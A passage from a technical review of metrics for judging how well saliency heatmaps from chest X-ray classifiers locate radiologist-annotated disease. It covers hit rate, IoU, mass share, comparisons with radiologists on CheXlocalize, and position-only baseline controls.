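$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i$$

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced this test as the pointing game, to check whether a heatmap could pick out one kind of object in a photograph, such as an elephant next to a zebra. Hit rate needs no threshold, and a coarse heatmap can do well on it. But only the heatmap's highest point affects the result, and even a random point has a 25% chance of landing inside an annotation that covers a quarter of the image.

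Arras and colleagues proposed two scores that take in more of the heatmap. They worked with computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and a network that answered questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because the background was plain, they could be fairly sure which object held the answer. They objected to IoU because it favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, although a network may need only part of it. Their alternatives are

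$$\text{mass share}=\frac{\sum_{u\in G}H(u)}{\sum_{u\in\Omega}H(u)},\qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|P_K\cap G|}{K},\quad K=|G|$$

Here $H(u)$ is the heat at pixel $u$, $\Omega$ is the whole image, and $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ hottest pixels. Mass share is the fraction of the total heat that falls inside the annotation. Rank accuracy selects the hottest pixels in the image, as many as there are pixels in the annotation, and counts how many fall inside it.

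Low heat across the rest of the image can greatly reduce the mass share. For example, a 100-pixel image might have an 8-pixel lesion, with a heat of 1 on the lesion and 0.1 everywhere else. A threshold of 0.5 selects the lesion exactly, for an IoU of 1, but the mass share is only $8/17.2$, or 0.47. Subtracting the minimum heat from every pixel first would raise the mass share to 1. Mass shares from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both state how they normalised the heatmaps.

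The haze doesn't affect rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixels. Since $P_K$ and $G$ have the same size, rank accuracy is the Dice score the heatmap would get if its threshold were set to match the annotation's area. This removes the penalty for a wrong size, but only because the size comes from the annotation. The meaning of a high score also depends on what was annotated. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies rank accuracy to CT scans with an outline of the whole liver, so a high score there shows that the heat is in the liver but not that it is on a lesion.

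Pixel average precision summarises every threshold at once. At a threshold $\tau_l$, precision is the share of selected pixels that are inside the annotation, and recall is the share of the annotation that the selection covers. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision, weighted by the gain in recall:

$$\mathrm{PxAP}=\sum_l \mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big[\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big]$$

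A heatmap scores high if its values are generally higher at the annotated pixels than elsewhere. As with IoU, the score is lower if part of the lesion has low values.

Enrichment divides the mass share by the share of the image that the annotation covers:

$$E=\frac{\text{mass share}}{|G|/|\Omega|}$$

Heat spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1, whatever the size of the annotation. Chapagai and colleagues applied the formula to the whole chest, not to lesions. They used it because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change the raw share. The maximum enrichment is $|\Omega|/|G|$, which makes averages over different findings awkward. Enrichment can reach 50 for a lesion that covers 2% of the image, but only 4 for an enlarged heart that covers 25%.

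### Three heatmaps on a small grid

These scores can disagree even on very simple heatmaps. On an invented 10-by-10 image, the reference annotation is 2 pixels high and 4 wide. Each of three heatmaps has uniform heat inside one region and none outside it:

- **Map A** is a 6-by-6 block that contains the whole annotation, with its peak inside the annotation.
- **Map B** is 4 pixels, all inside the annotation.
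- **Map C** is a copy of the annotation moved 2 pixels sideways, with its peak in the half that lies outside.

Each map's peak is a pixel very slightly hotter than its neighbours, and this difference affects only the hit column. For rank accuracy, pixels with equal heat are ordered at random, and the table gives the expected value.

| Map | IoU | Dice | IoP | Hit | Mass share | Rank accuracy | Pixel average precision | Enrichment |
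|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 | Yes | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.78 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 12.50 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 6.25 |

Map A includes all 8 annotated pixels but covers 36 in total, so its IoU is $8/36$. Map C includes only 4 annotated pixels, but it and the annotation together cover just 12, so its IoU is $4/12$. IoU therefore ranks C above A, as does every other score in the table except hit rate, which ranks A higher.

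It isn't obvious whether Map A or Map C is better. Map A includes the entire lesion but highlights more than a third of the image. Map C is the right size and half of it is on the lesion, but its hottest point is on healthy tissue. Map B misses half of the lesion, yet it comes first or joint first on every score. Its IoP, mass share and enrichment are all at their maximum, so none of them would reveal the missing half.

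Many papers count the cases whose IoU reaches a cut-off instead of averaging the IoU. At a cut-off of 0.1 all three maps pass, at 0.25 only B and C do, and at 0.5 only B does. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that with a cut-off of 0.5, an IoU of 1% and one of 49.9% both count as zero. On a collection of bird photographs, the share of cases above the cut-off had reached 98%, while the average IoU was 73%. The paper recommends reporting both.

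### Which cases to include

Researchers can average scores over every annotated finding or only over those that the classifier detected. Chapagai and colleagues did both on the Stanford X-rays. The hit rate of their convolutional network was 0.541 over all annotated findings and 0.687 over the detected ones. They also trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Its hit rate was 0.368 over all findings but 0.151 over the detected ones, so leaving out missed findings doesn't always raise the score. Leaving them out also gives each classifier a different set of patients, and a classifier that detects only obvious disease gets an easier set.

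The choice of which cases to include in the average can also reverse a ranking. Wienholt and colleagues built MedicalPatchNet, a classifier that divides an X-ray into 64 patches, judges each one separately and averages the results. Its heatmap shows how much each patch contributed. When they averaged IoU only over cases with both an annotation and a selected region, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored highest, with 0.238 against 0.168 for MedicalPatchNet. When they added the false positives and false negatives, MedicalPatchNet came first, with 0.069 against 0.054.

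The second comparison adds cases that lack either an annotation or a selected region, so each has an IoU of zero. The wider average therefore depends heavily on how often a method selects a region when the finding is present and selects nothing when it is absent, which reflects detection more than localisation. MedicalPatchNet's win in this comparison did not come from fitting lesions better.

Wienholt and colleagues consider the wider average more clinically relevant because it penalises misleading highlights in false alarms. This makes sense if heatmaps are meant to find lesions, but less sense if they are meant to explain predictions. In one of their examples, the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax, and all four heatmap methods highlighted the patient's chest tube. That would be a very helpful explanation of the error for a doctor, but its IoU is zero.

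Grad-CAM heatmaps can be zero everywhere, so scoring also requires a rule for blank heatmaps. Chapagai and colleagues counted them as misses, while Arras and colleagues discarded them. Discarding them favors methods that often produce blank heatmaps.

### Several lesions in one image

A patient can have several nodules, or fluid on both sides of the chest, so an image can have several annotations for one finding. The most common solution is to merge them into one. Chapagai and colleagues did this with the 1,660 boxes on the VinDr-CXR test images, which left 1,243 image-finding pairs. After merging, a hit on any one lesion counts as a hit for the whole image, even if the heatmap misses the others.

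Qiu kept the boxes separate and compared a single predicted box with each of them. This can penalise a perfect heatmap. If the heatmap highlights two equal effusions exactly, the usual rule draws a box around only one of them, which scores 1 while the other scores 0. Comparing the selected pixels with a merged annotation would give an IoU of 1. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) uses a more lenient rule for photographs and takes the best match between any predicted box and any annotated box. Under that rule, a heatmap that highlights only one of five nodules could get a perfect score.

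Faruqui and Dubey merged the boxes to compute mass share but added a coverage score, the share of individual boxes that the heatmap covers. A box counts as covered if at least 1% of its pixels are among the warmest half of the heatmap. This threshold is very low, and they found that diffuse heatmaps from ordinary training often met it even though most of their heat fell outside the boxes. A stricter version would be a good way to measure whether a heatmap highlights every lesion.

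### Averages and intervals

Findings differ in difficulty and number of examples, so the average score also depends on how researchers weight them. They can pool all annotations, which gives each one the same weight, or average within each finding first and then across findings. In ChestX-ray14, pooling gives atelectasis more than twice the weight of nodules. Qiu measured how often class activation mapping reached an IoU of 0.1. For the same heatmaps, the rate was 0.527 with pooled boxes and 0.484 when averaged over findings.

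A pooled average reflects the mix of diseases in the collection, which may not resemble the mix at any hospital. Averaging the scores for each finding avoids this but gives rare findings a lot of influence. Wienholt and colleagues tested MedicalPatchNet's heatmap with and without weighting by the predicted probability. The weighted version had the higher hit rate on seven of the ten findings, but the unweighted version had the higher average, 0.485 against 0.471. Without pneumothorax, the unweighted average would fall to 0.451, below the weighted version's 0.468. The unweighted version's hit rate on pneumothorax was 0.794, with an interval from 0.5 to 1, so the ranking depended on a handful of patients.

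Researchers usually compute such an interval with the bootstrap. For a test set of 500 patients, they draw 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the average. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two heatmap methods, they score both on the same draws and take the difference each time.

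The draws should be of patients, not annotations, because annotations from one patient share the same body and often the same image and heatmap. If researchers treat them as independent, the interval will usually be too narrow. This makes little difference in ChestX-ray14, where 787 of the 880 annotated images have only one box. It matters more in CheXlocalize, where Qiu converted the outlines to 2,744 boxes on 584 images. VinDr-CXR's test set has no patient identifiers, so Chapagai and colleagues had to resample X-rays instead.

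Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were in the test set. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of annotator, threshold or box rule.

### Matching the score to the clinical question

Hit rate suits a heatmap meant to direct a radiologist's attention to a nodule they might overlook, because the radiologist can judge the nodule's edges without help. But hit rate uses only the heatmap's peak pixel, while people look at the whole warm patch, so a peak just outside the outline might help as much as one just inside. A heatmap that highlights half the chest can also score a hit without narrowing the search. Reporting mass share alongside hit rate would reveal when a heatmap is this diffuse.

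IoU or Dice is more suitable for measuring the extent of disease, because a doctor who wants to know whether a tumour has grown, or how much of a lung has collapsed, needs the right boundary. However, neither score shows whether the highlighted region is too large or too small. A region half the size of the lesion and entirely inside it has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a region twice the lesion's size that contains it. Researchers should therefore also report the ratio of the region's area to the lesion's.

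To explain a prediction, a heatmap has to show what the classifier relied on, which may be only part of the lesion. In that case, mass share is fairer than IoU because it doesn't penalize the heatmap for not highlighting the rest of the lesion, though it still counts heat on the surrounding tissue as a mistake.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how much of the heat falls inside the chest. This makes more sense than scoring against the lesion when the question is whether a classifier relies on printed text or markers at the edge of the film. It needs only an outline of the chest, which software can draw, so it also works for patients without the disease.

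## Comparing heatmaps with a second group of radiologists

Even a well-chosen overlap score is hard to interpret on its own. An average IoU of 0.4 would be poor if radiologists usually reached 0.9 with each other, but very good if they reached 0.45. Some researchers therefore ask a second group of radiologists to mark the same images, and score those marks against the reference annotations just as they score the heatmaps. The radiologists' score is a rough ceiling, and the heatmaps' distance below it is the relative gap:

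$$\text{gap}=\frac{H-M}{H}$$

Here $H$ is the radiologists' average score and $M$ is the heatmaps' average score.

Even a high heatmap score is ambiguous without a measure of how well radiologists agree with each other. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai chest X-ray system that learned only from image-level labels. On 4,549 annotated cases, its heatmaps located an average of 77.9% of lesions at an IoU cut-off of 0.5. In PadChest-GR, the median IoU between two radiologists' boxes was 0.530, so only a little more than half of the second radiologists' boxes would have met that cut-off. The Thai heatmaps may be unusually good, or the lesions may have been unusually large and obvious. Annotations of the same X-rays by a second group of radiologists would help to settle this.

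### The CheXlocalize comparison

CheXlocalize has the two sets of outlines needed to compare heatmaps with a second group of radiologists. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) created it for *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, which compares heatmaps with radiologists on ten findings in 668 test images from 500 patients.

Saporta and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) on image-level labels. They tested seven heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, occlusion, and three that trace the class score back to individual pixels (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation). They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on all three networks, and the rest only on DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so they used it for the main comparison.

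The researchers made some choices that favored the heatmaps. For each network type, they saved 120 versions at different points in training, picked the ten best for each finding and averaged their heatmaps. They also averaged IoU only over cases with both an annotation and a selected region, so a finding that the classifier missed didn't count against the heatmap. Leaving out these misses was fair because the radiologists knew the correct labels when they drew their outlines. The researchers set the thresholds with Otsu's method, and tuning them on validation images instead made no significant difference to the comparison.

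| Heatmaps compared with radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (95% interval) | 24.0% (18.2–29.6%) | 29.4% (23.1–35.5%) |
| Gap for lung lesions (95% interval) | 76.2% (59.1–87.5%) | 65.9% (35.3–91.7%) |
| Findings where heatmaps did significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings with no significant difference | 3 | 3 |
| Findings where heatmaps did significantly better | 2 | 0 |

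These percentages are relative to the radiologists' scores. The radiologists' average hit rate was 0.814, so a gap of 29.4% puts the heatmaps at about 0.57. Lung lesions had the largest gap on both scores, but only about 14 test images show one, so the intervals are wide.

The result for support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes, is better established because nearly half of the images contain one. The classifier detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it. Yet the heatmaps had a mean IoU of only 0.163, and their hit rate was 0.355, compared with 0.933 for the radiologists.

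A classifier may need only a short piece of one tube to know that a device is present, which would explain the low IoU. It wouldn't explain the low hit rate, since a peak on any part of any device counts as a hit. Perhaps many peaks fell just beside a thin tube. The classifier may also have relied on something that accompanies devices, or the heatmaps may have shown its evidence in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they conclude that heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

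### When heatmaps score above the ceiling

The heatmaps had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, the heatmaps' IoU was more than double the radiologists'.

Grad-CAM is probably not better than a radiologist at finding consolidation. The second group's representative points fell inside the reference outline in only 51% of consolidation cases, so the two groups often disagreed about where the disease was, and the human benchmark was low. The heatmaps' hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

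Atelectasis needs a different explanation, because 87% of the radiologists' points were inside the reference outline. The size of the outlines may be responsible, since Qiu found that the second group usually drew smaller regions than the reference group. A radiologist's outline that lies entirely inside the reference outline but has only 30% of its area gets an IoU of 0.30. A heatmap region with 1.5 times the area of the reference outline that covers 70% of it gets an IoU of $0.7/1.8$, or 0.39. The heatmap scores higher, even though more than half of its region is on tissue that neither radiologist marked.

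The human benchmark measures how well two groups of radiologists agree, so it reflects any difference in their drawing habits and isn't the highest possible score. Saporta and colleagues mention that radiologists in different institutions and countries may learn to recognise diseases differently. A heatmap method could beat the second group just by producing regions of the size the reference group preferred.

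Scoring the heatmaps against both groups would be a simple safeguard against a result that depends on which group is the reference. IoU is symmetric, so swapping the groups leaves the radiologists' score unchanged, but it can change the heatmaps' score a lot. If the heatmaps agreed with each group about as well as the groups agreed with each other, that would be much stronger evidence of expert-level localisation.

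### Size, shape and confidence

Saporta and colleagues used regressions to find out which lesions the heatmaps located badly. They measured four properties of each reference outline:

- **Size:** the lesion's area as a share of the image.
- **Elongation:** the long side of the smallest rectangle that encloses the lesion, divided by the short side.
- **Irrectangularity:** the share of that rectangle that the lesion leaves empty. An oval scores about 0.21, and a curved tube scores much higher.
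- **Number of instances:** how many separate regions the radiologists drew.

They rescaled each property from 0 to 1 within each finding, then fitted a separate line for each property. Each slope is therefore the predicted difference in IoU between the property's lowest and highest values. The slope was 0.566 for size, −0.425 for elongation and −0.256 for irrectangularity. The slope for the number of instances, −0.115, was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The slopes for hit rate had the same signs. Because each regression used a single property, the slopes don't measure how much elongation matters among lesions of equal size.

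Small lesions tend to get a low IoU whether a heatmap or a radiologist marks them, so the regressions on the gap between the two are more informative. Heatmaps also fell further behind radiologists in IoU when lesions were small, elongated or irregular. The gap in hit rate was related to size, elongation, irregularity and the number of instances.

Later results fit this pattern. The Thai system did best on lung opacity, where it located 89% of lesions, and worst on pneumothorax, which is often a thin strip, where it located 64%. Wienholt and colleagues split the CheXlocalize annotations at the median size, 9.9% of the image, and measured MedicalPatchNet's hit rate on each half. The hit rate was 0.788 for large pleural effusions and 0.345 for small ones. For atelectasis, it was 0.746 for large regions and 0.364 for small ones. For lung lesions, it was 1.000 and 0.231, although the fractions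 suggest that the first figure comes from a single large lesion. Part of the difference must be due to chance, because a random point is more likely to fall inside a large region.

This is a poor pattern for clinical use because a radiologist is more likely to need help finding a small nodule than a large effusion.

Saporta and colleagues also found that IoU rose with the model's predicted probability of the finding. The rank correlation was 0.285 over all findings and 0.690 for pleural effusion. They suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the model makes a confident positive prediction. But this analysis included false positives and false negatives, which have an IoU of zero. If false positives tend to have lower probabilities than true positives, that alone would produce a correlation, even if confidence were unrelated to how well the heatmaps locate real lesions. When they looked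 only at patients with the finding and used hits instead of IoU, confidence was positively correlated with localisation for four of the ten findings, which is weaker support for relying on heatmaps when the model is confident.

### How much the coarse grid explains

Saporta and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps' low resolution causes much of the problem. Interpolation enlarged Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid to around 2000 by 2000 pixels, so each value covered a square about 143 pixels wide. That is about 2.5 centimetres on a typical chest X-ray, too coarse to follow the edge of a small nodule or a catheter.

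As expected, a radiologist who inspected the heatmap regions with the researchers found that they were usually larger than the experts' outlines and crossed clear anatomical boundaries. When a patient had several separate lesions, the heatmap often merged them into one large patch. Qiu measured a similar excess on ChestX-ray14 with an even coarser 7-by-7 grid. The median Grad-CAM box had 2.8 times the area of the radiologist's box, which limits IoU to 0.36 even when the boxes are perfectly centred.

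However, the grid can't fully explain the gap. A coarse heatmap can still score well on hit rate, but the average gap was larger for hit rate than for IoU, so many heatmaps must have peaked in the wrong place.

If resolution were the main limit on heatmap accuracy, Integrated Gradients should have beaten Grad-CAM, because it gives every pixel its own value. It generally did worse, and its heatmaps were so speckled that Saporta and colleagues had to blur them before computing IoU.

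### Networks trained to locate disease

The upper limit for a heatmap's score could come from a second group of radiologists or from a network trained on annotations of the disease's location. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared eight heatmap methods with such networks on two public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. It used the area under the precision-recall curve as the score, which is close to the pixel average precision described earlier.

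On pneumothorax, the heatmap methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained to draw outlines, scored 0.404. On pneumonia, the heatmap methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while RetinaNet, a network trained to draw boxes, scored 0.596. The best heatmaps came fairly close to RetinaNet on pneumonia, but not to the U-Net on pneumothorax, which is thinner and more irregular.

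A network should do better at a task it was trained for, but the comparison also shows that the images contained enough information to locate the disease better than the heatmaps did. Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network when the goal is to locate disease. This is good advice for a hospital that wants software to locate a pneumothorax, but a U-Net's outline doesn't explain why a separate classifier predicted one.

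Arun and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps stayed similar when they trained the same type of network again (repeatability) or used a different type (reproducibility). Most heatmap methods were less consistent than the networks trained on locations. An inconsistent heatmap is awkward for a clinician, who could see the highlighted area move after a software update. But it isn't necessarily wrong, because two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. The study also checked whether heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's tests.

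In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested heatmaps on subtly altered chest X-rays. The alterations could reduce the AUROC of a commercial vendor's prototype by 8.6% without affecting the heatmap. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. The study did not repeat the comparison with trained localisation networks, but it suggests that a heatmap could keep a good overlap score while the prediction it accompanies gets worse.

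### A network with a built-in explanation

Most of these methods explain a network after training, but MedicalPatchNet (Wienholt and colleagues, preprint 2025, published February 2026) has its explanation built in. It divides the image into 64 squares, scores each one using only the evidence inside it, and averages the results. Its heatmap therefore shows exactly how much each square raised or lowered the final score. It doesn't show what inside a square mattered, and a square is more than 4 centimetres wide on a typical X-ray. To smooth the blocks, Wienholt and colleagues shift the image slightly many times and average the resulting heatmaps.

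Judging squares separately reduced accuracy only slightly on the ten CheXlocalize findings, where the mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. Accuracy fell more for pneumonia, which isn't among the ten. Its AUROC was 0.815 with these squares and 0.906 with squares four times as wide, presumably because diagnosing it depends on seeing a larger area.

The table compares MedicalPatchNet with Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. "Weighted" heatmaps multiply the scores by the predicted probability. IoU covers only cases with both an annotation and a selected region.

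| Finding | Hit rate: radiologists | Hit rate: Grad-CAM | Hit rate: weighted | Hit rate: unweighted | IoU: Grad-CAM | IoU: weighted | IoU: unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.395 | 0.210 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.490 | 0.389 | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.464 | 0.269 | 0.232 | 0.139 | 0.138 |
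| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.540 | 0.482 | 0.237 | 0.255 | 0.232 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.601 | 0.377 | 0.296 | 0.288 |
| Widened centre of the chest | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.419 | 0.320 | 0.289 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.281 | 0.564 | 0.146 | 0.071 | 0.109 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.466 | 0.372 | 0.174 | 0.221 | 0.069 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.498 | 0.794 | 0.232 | 0.167 | 0.235 |
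| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.409 | 0.668 | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.218 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.471 | 0.485 | 0.227 | 0.168 | 0.164 |

The weighted version had a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM on nine of the ten findings, although many of the differences are small compared with their intervals. The clearest improvement was on support devices, where the unweighted version scored 0.668 against Grad-CAM's 0.272. No version was best on every finding, and weighting raised the hit rate for an enlarged heart from 0.269 to 0.464 but lowered it for support devices from 0.668 to 0.409. These changes presumably arise because each shifted copy of the image is weighted by its own probability in the average, since multiplying a single heatmap by one probability can't move its peak.

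MedicalPatchNet's mean hit rate is still about 40% below the radiologists'. The gap was smaller in the 2022 study by Saporta and colleagues, at 29.4%, with Grad-CAM reaching about 0.57. Wienholt and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's averaging over ten selected versions of a network, whereas they used one. Saporta and colleagues also found that a single version did worse than the average, on all ten findings by IoU and on six by hit rate. A hospital would need to know whether a product uses a single version or an average before applying either result to it.

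Even so, the single MedicalPatchNet had higher hit rates than the 2022 ensemble on the ensemble's two weakest findings. The unweighted version scored 0.668 against 0.355 for support devices, and 0.564 against about 0.29 for lung lesions, though there were very few lung lesion cases. MedicalPatchNet's squares are wider than the cells of the 14-by-14 Grad-CAM grid, which is more evidence that coarseness was not the main reason the ensemble's peaks missed.

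On IoU, MedicalPatchNet did worse than Grad-CAM on most findings. Some of its scores seem to result from the choice of threshold. The weighted and unweighted versions have almost identical IoUs on lung opacity, atelectasis, an enlarged heart and a widened centre of the chest. This would happen if the tuned threshold selected nearly the whole image, because the IoU would then roughly equal the share of the image that the annotation covers, almost regardless of where the heat was.

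Enlarged heart shows one of the largest differences in hit rate, with 0.464 for the heatmaps and 0.972 for the radiologists. Wienholt and colleagues note that heatmaps typically highlight the heart's edges, and a peak there can easily fall just outside the outline and count as a miss.

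## Checking that position, size and threshold do not make the score

Comparing heatmaps with radiologists gives a rough upper limit for the scores. The scores also need a baseline, because a region can overlap a finding by position alone. Patients face the detector in much the same way for every chest X-ray, so the heart is always near the middle, and fluid usually collects at the bottom of the lungs. A box in the same place on every image will therefore overlap many findings.

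In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured how well a fixed guess can score. They averaged the annotations from all their training and validation images into one map, then scored it on every test patient as if it were a heatmap. On pneumonia, the average map scored 0.465 (area under the precision-recall curve), higher than seven of the eight heatmap methods and 78% of RetinaNet's score, which had the benefit of training on boxes. On pneumothorax, it scored 0.142. Four heatmap methods did significantly worse, and three, including Grad-CAM, were not significantly different. Only XRAI, which builds its heatmap from whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than the average map on both diseases.

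The average map has an advantage because it comes from location annotations that the classifiers never had. Still, a heatmap meant to explain one patient's prediction should score higher than one that is the same for every patient.

Arun and colleagues also scored heatmaps from networks with random weights. For pneumonia, only four of the eight methods scored significantly higher with the trained network, and two scored significantly higher with the random one.

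*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* had already shown that a map can score well on everyday photographs through position alone. Choe and colleagues tested a map that was brightest at the centre of the image and faded evenly in every direction. It scored well because photographers tend to centre their subject. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, boxes from the centred map reached an IoU of 0.5 on 52.5% of images, compared with 63.5% for class activation mapping. On bird photographs, the figures were 59.7% and 68.8%.

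### Moving the box somewhere else

Qiu applied this check to chest X-rays, using three position controls. Each is a box with the same width and height as the heatmap's box, so only the position differs. One control shifts the box, one places it at random, and one centres it in the image. Qiu credits the practice to Choe and colleagues, but they tested only the centred map and did not match its size to another method's box.

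For each finding, Qiu compared the heatmap's box with the best-scoring control. A box counted as a success if its overlap with the annotation reached 0.1, measured by IoU and separately by IoP (the shared area divided by the area of the predicted box). Qiu used McNemar's test, which ignores cases where both boxes succeed or both fail. If the heatmap's position were no better than the control's, the heatmap's box should succeed in about half of the remaining cases.

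A heatmap can have a very low score and still contain some information about position. By IoP, Grad-CAM's box succeeded on only 13% of nodules. In the weakest of three training runs, Grad-CAM's box succeeded and the control failed on seven nodules, and the opposite never happened. If neither box were better, the chance of a split that lopsided, in either direction, would be $2\times(1/2)^7$, or about 0.016. Because Qiu was testing seven findings at once, a correction multiplied this value by four, to 0.0625, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Nodules therefore did not count as a win by IoP, though they did by IoU.

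The test is strict because it chooses the best control using the same data it then uses for testing, which favours the control. In Qiu's simulations, a heatmap with no information about position won only about 0.1% of the time. The counts of wins are probably too low, if anything.

### How much of the score is position

On ChestX-ray14, boxes from class activation mapping had an average success rate of 0.484 by IoU across the eight annotated findings. The best controls averaged 0.371, so a box in the wrong place could achieve about three quarters of the score. For Grad-CAM, the averages were 0.533 and 0.363, so a misplaced box could achieve about two thirds.

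Enlarged hearts were the extreme case. By IoP, a control for class activation mapping that used a fixed box succeeded on every one, because the boxes were large and only a tenth of each had to fall on the heart. This undermines a common kind of evidence. For example, *Using Radiomics as Prior Knowledge for Thorax Disease Classification and Localization* (2020) presents attention maps that line up with the boxes around enlarged hearts as a success for its model. The maps may well be good, but a match on enlarged hearts does very little to show it.

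Qiu excluded the enlarged heart and counted wins on the other seven findings. Class activation mapping beat its controls on two of them by either measure. Grad-CAM did so on three by IoP and four by IoU. Two other types of network also gave counts of two to four. By IoP, the control for pneumonia scored higher than class activation mapping, and effusion accounted for 46% of that method's total margin over its controls.

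Class activation mapping had a higher average IoP on CheXlocalize than on ChestX-ray14 (0.653 compared with 0.490), but the best controls rose even more, from 0.392 to 0.606. Its margin over them fell by about half, so the higher average does not mean that the heatmaps worked better on CheXlocalize. Grad-CAM averaged 0.598 on CheXlocalize, slightly below its controls at 0.606, though a difference that small is well within the variation between training runs.

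### Whether radiologists beat the controls

A heatmap's failure to beat the controls would mean very little if people couldn't beat them either. CheXlocalize has outlines from two groups, so Qiu treated the second group's boxes as predictions, scored them against the reference group's, and then moved them in the same way as the heatmaps' boxes. Qiu also swapped the groups' roles, and tried drawing one box around everything a group had marked instead of a box around each separate patch.

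| Source of the predicted box | Box rule | Findings won by IoP | Findings won by IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | Separate patches | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | Separate patches | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Second group of radiologists | Separate patches | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reference group of radiologists | Separate patches | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Class activation mapping | One box around everything | 2 of 7 | not reported |
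| Grad-CAM | One box around everything | 2 of 7 | not reported |
| Second group of radiologists | One box around everything | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Reference group of radiologists | One box around everything | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The totals vary because Qiu dropped any finding on which a control was already at the maximum. Radiologists won on four to seven findings, depending on the construction, and did better than the two heatmap methods with every construction. They had a small advantage because the comparison included only the 1,294 cases that both groups had marked, which removed some disagreements. This excluded only 40 cases, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

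I'd expect most readers to be surprised that radiologists didn't win everywhere.

This is probably because some findings are so large and central that almost any box of the right size overlaps them by a tenth. A control can't separate good localisation from bad in those cases, but a stricter cut-off would help.

The count drops from seven findings to four when the groups swap places, even though the annotations are exactly the same. The second group drew smaller regions. A small box usually misses the finding when it is moved, which makes the control easy to beat, whereas a large box often still touches it. Qiu holds that the number of wins is comparable between heatmap methods even when their boxes differ in size, but the radiologists' results suggest otherwise. A method that produces tight boxes probably has an easier test.

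### What a win or a loss means

Beating all three controls doesn't prove that a heatmap responds to the individual patient. Suppose a method highlighted the bottom of the lungs on every X-ray. It would score well on effusions and beat a shifted, random or centred box without having found anything. Comparing it with the average map that Arun and colleagues used would expose this, because that map also reflects where each disease usually is. Another option is to score each annotation against the heatmap of a different patient with the same finding.

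Qin and colleagues used a control with a similar weakness. They kept the heatmap fixed and shifted the radiologist's ellipse at random, then measured how many standard deviations the score at the real position was above the average score at the shifted positions. The median was 2.29, but there were only 24 image-finding pairs, and 11 of them were enlarged hearts. A heatmap that highlighted the middle of every chest could also get a high value on those 11. For the five cases of atelectasis, the median was 1.21.

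A heatmap that scores worse than a control doesn't necessarily misrepresent the classifier, either. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* gives an example in which water is a better sign of a duck than the duck's feet are. A map of the true evidence will then be warmer on the water than on the feet, so no threshold can select the whole duck without the water. Likewise, a chest tube could be a better sign of a pneumothorax than parts of the pneumothorax itself.

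### The size of the region

Position controls hold size constant, so they don't measure how much size affects the score. A box that contains the whole annotation and has $\rho$ times its area has an IoU of $1/\rho$, the maximum for its size. It therefore passes a cut-off of 0.1 if its area is at most 10 times the annotation's. The limit is 4 times for a cut-off of 0.25 and 2 times for 0.5.

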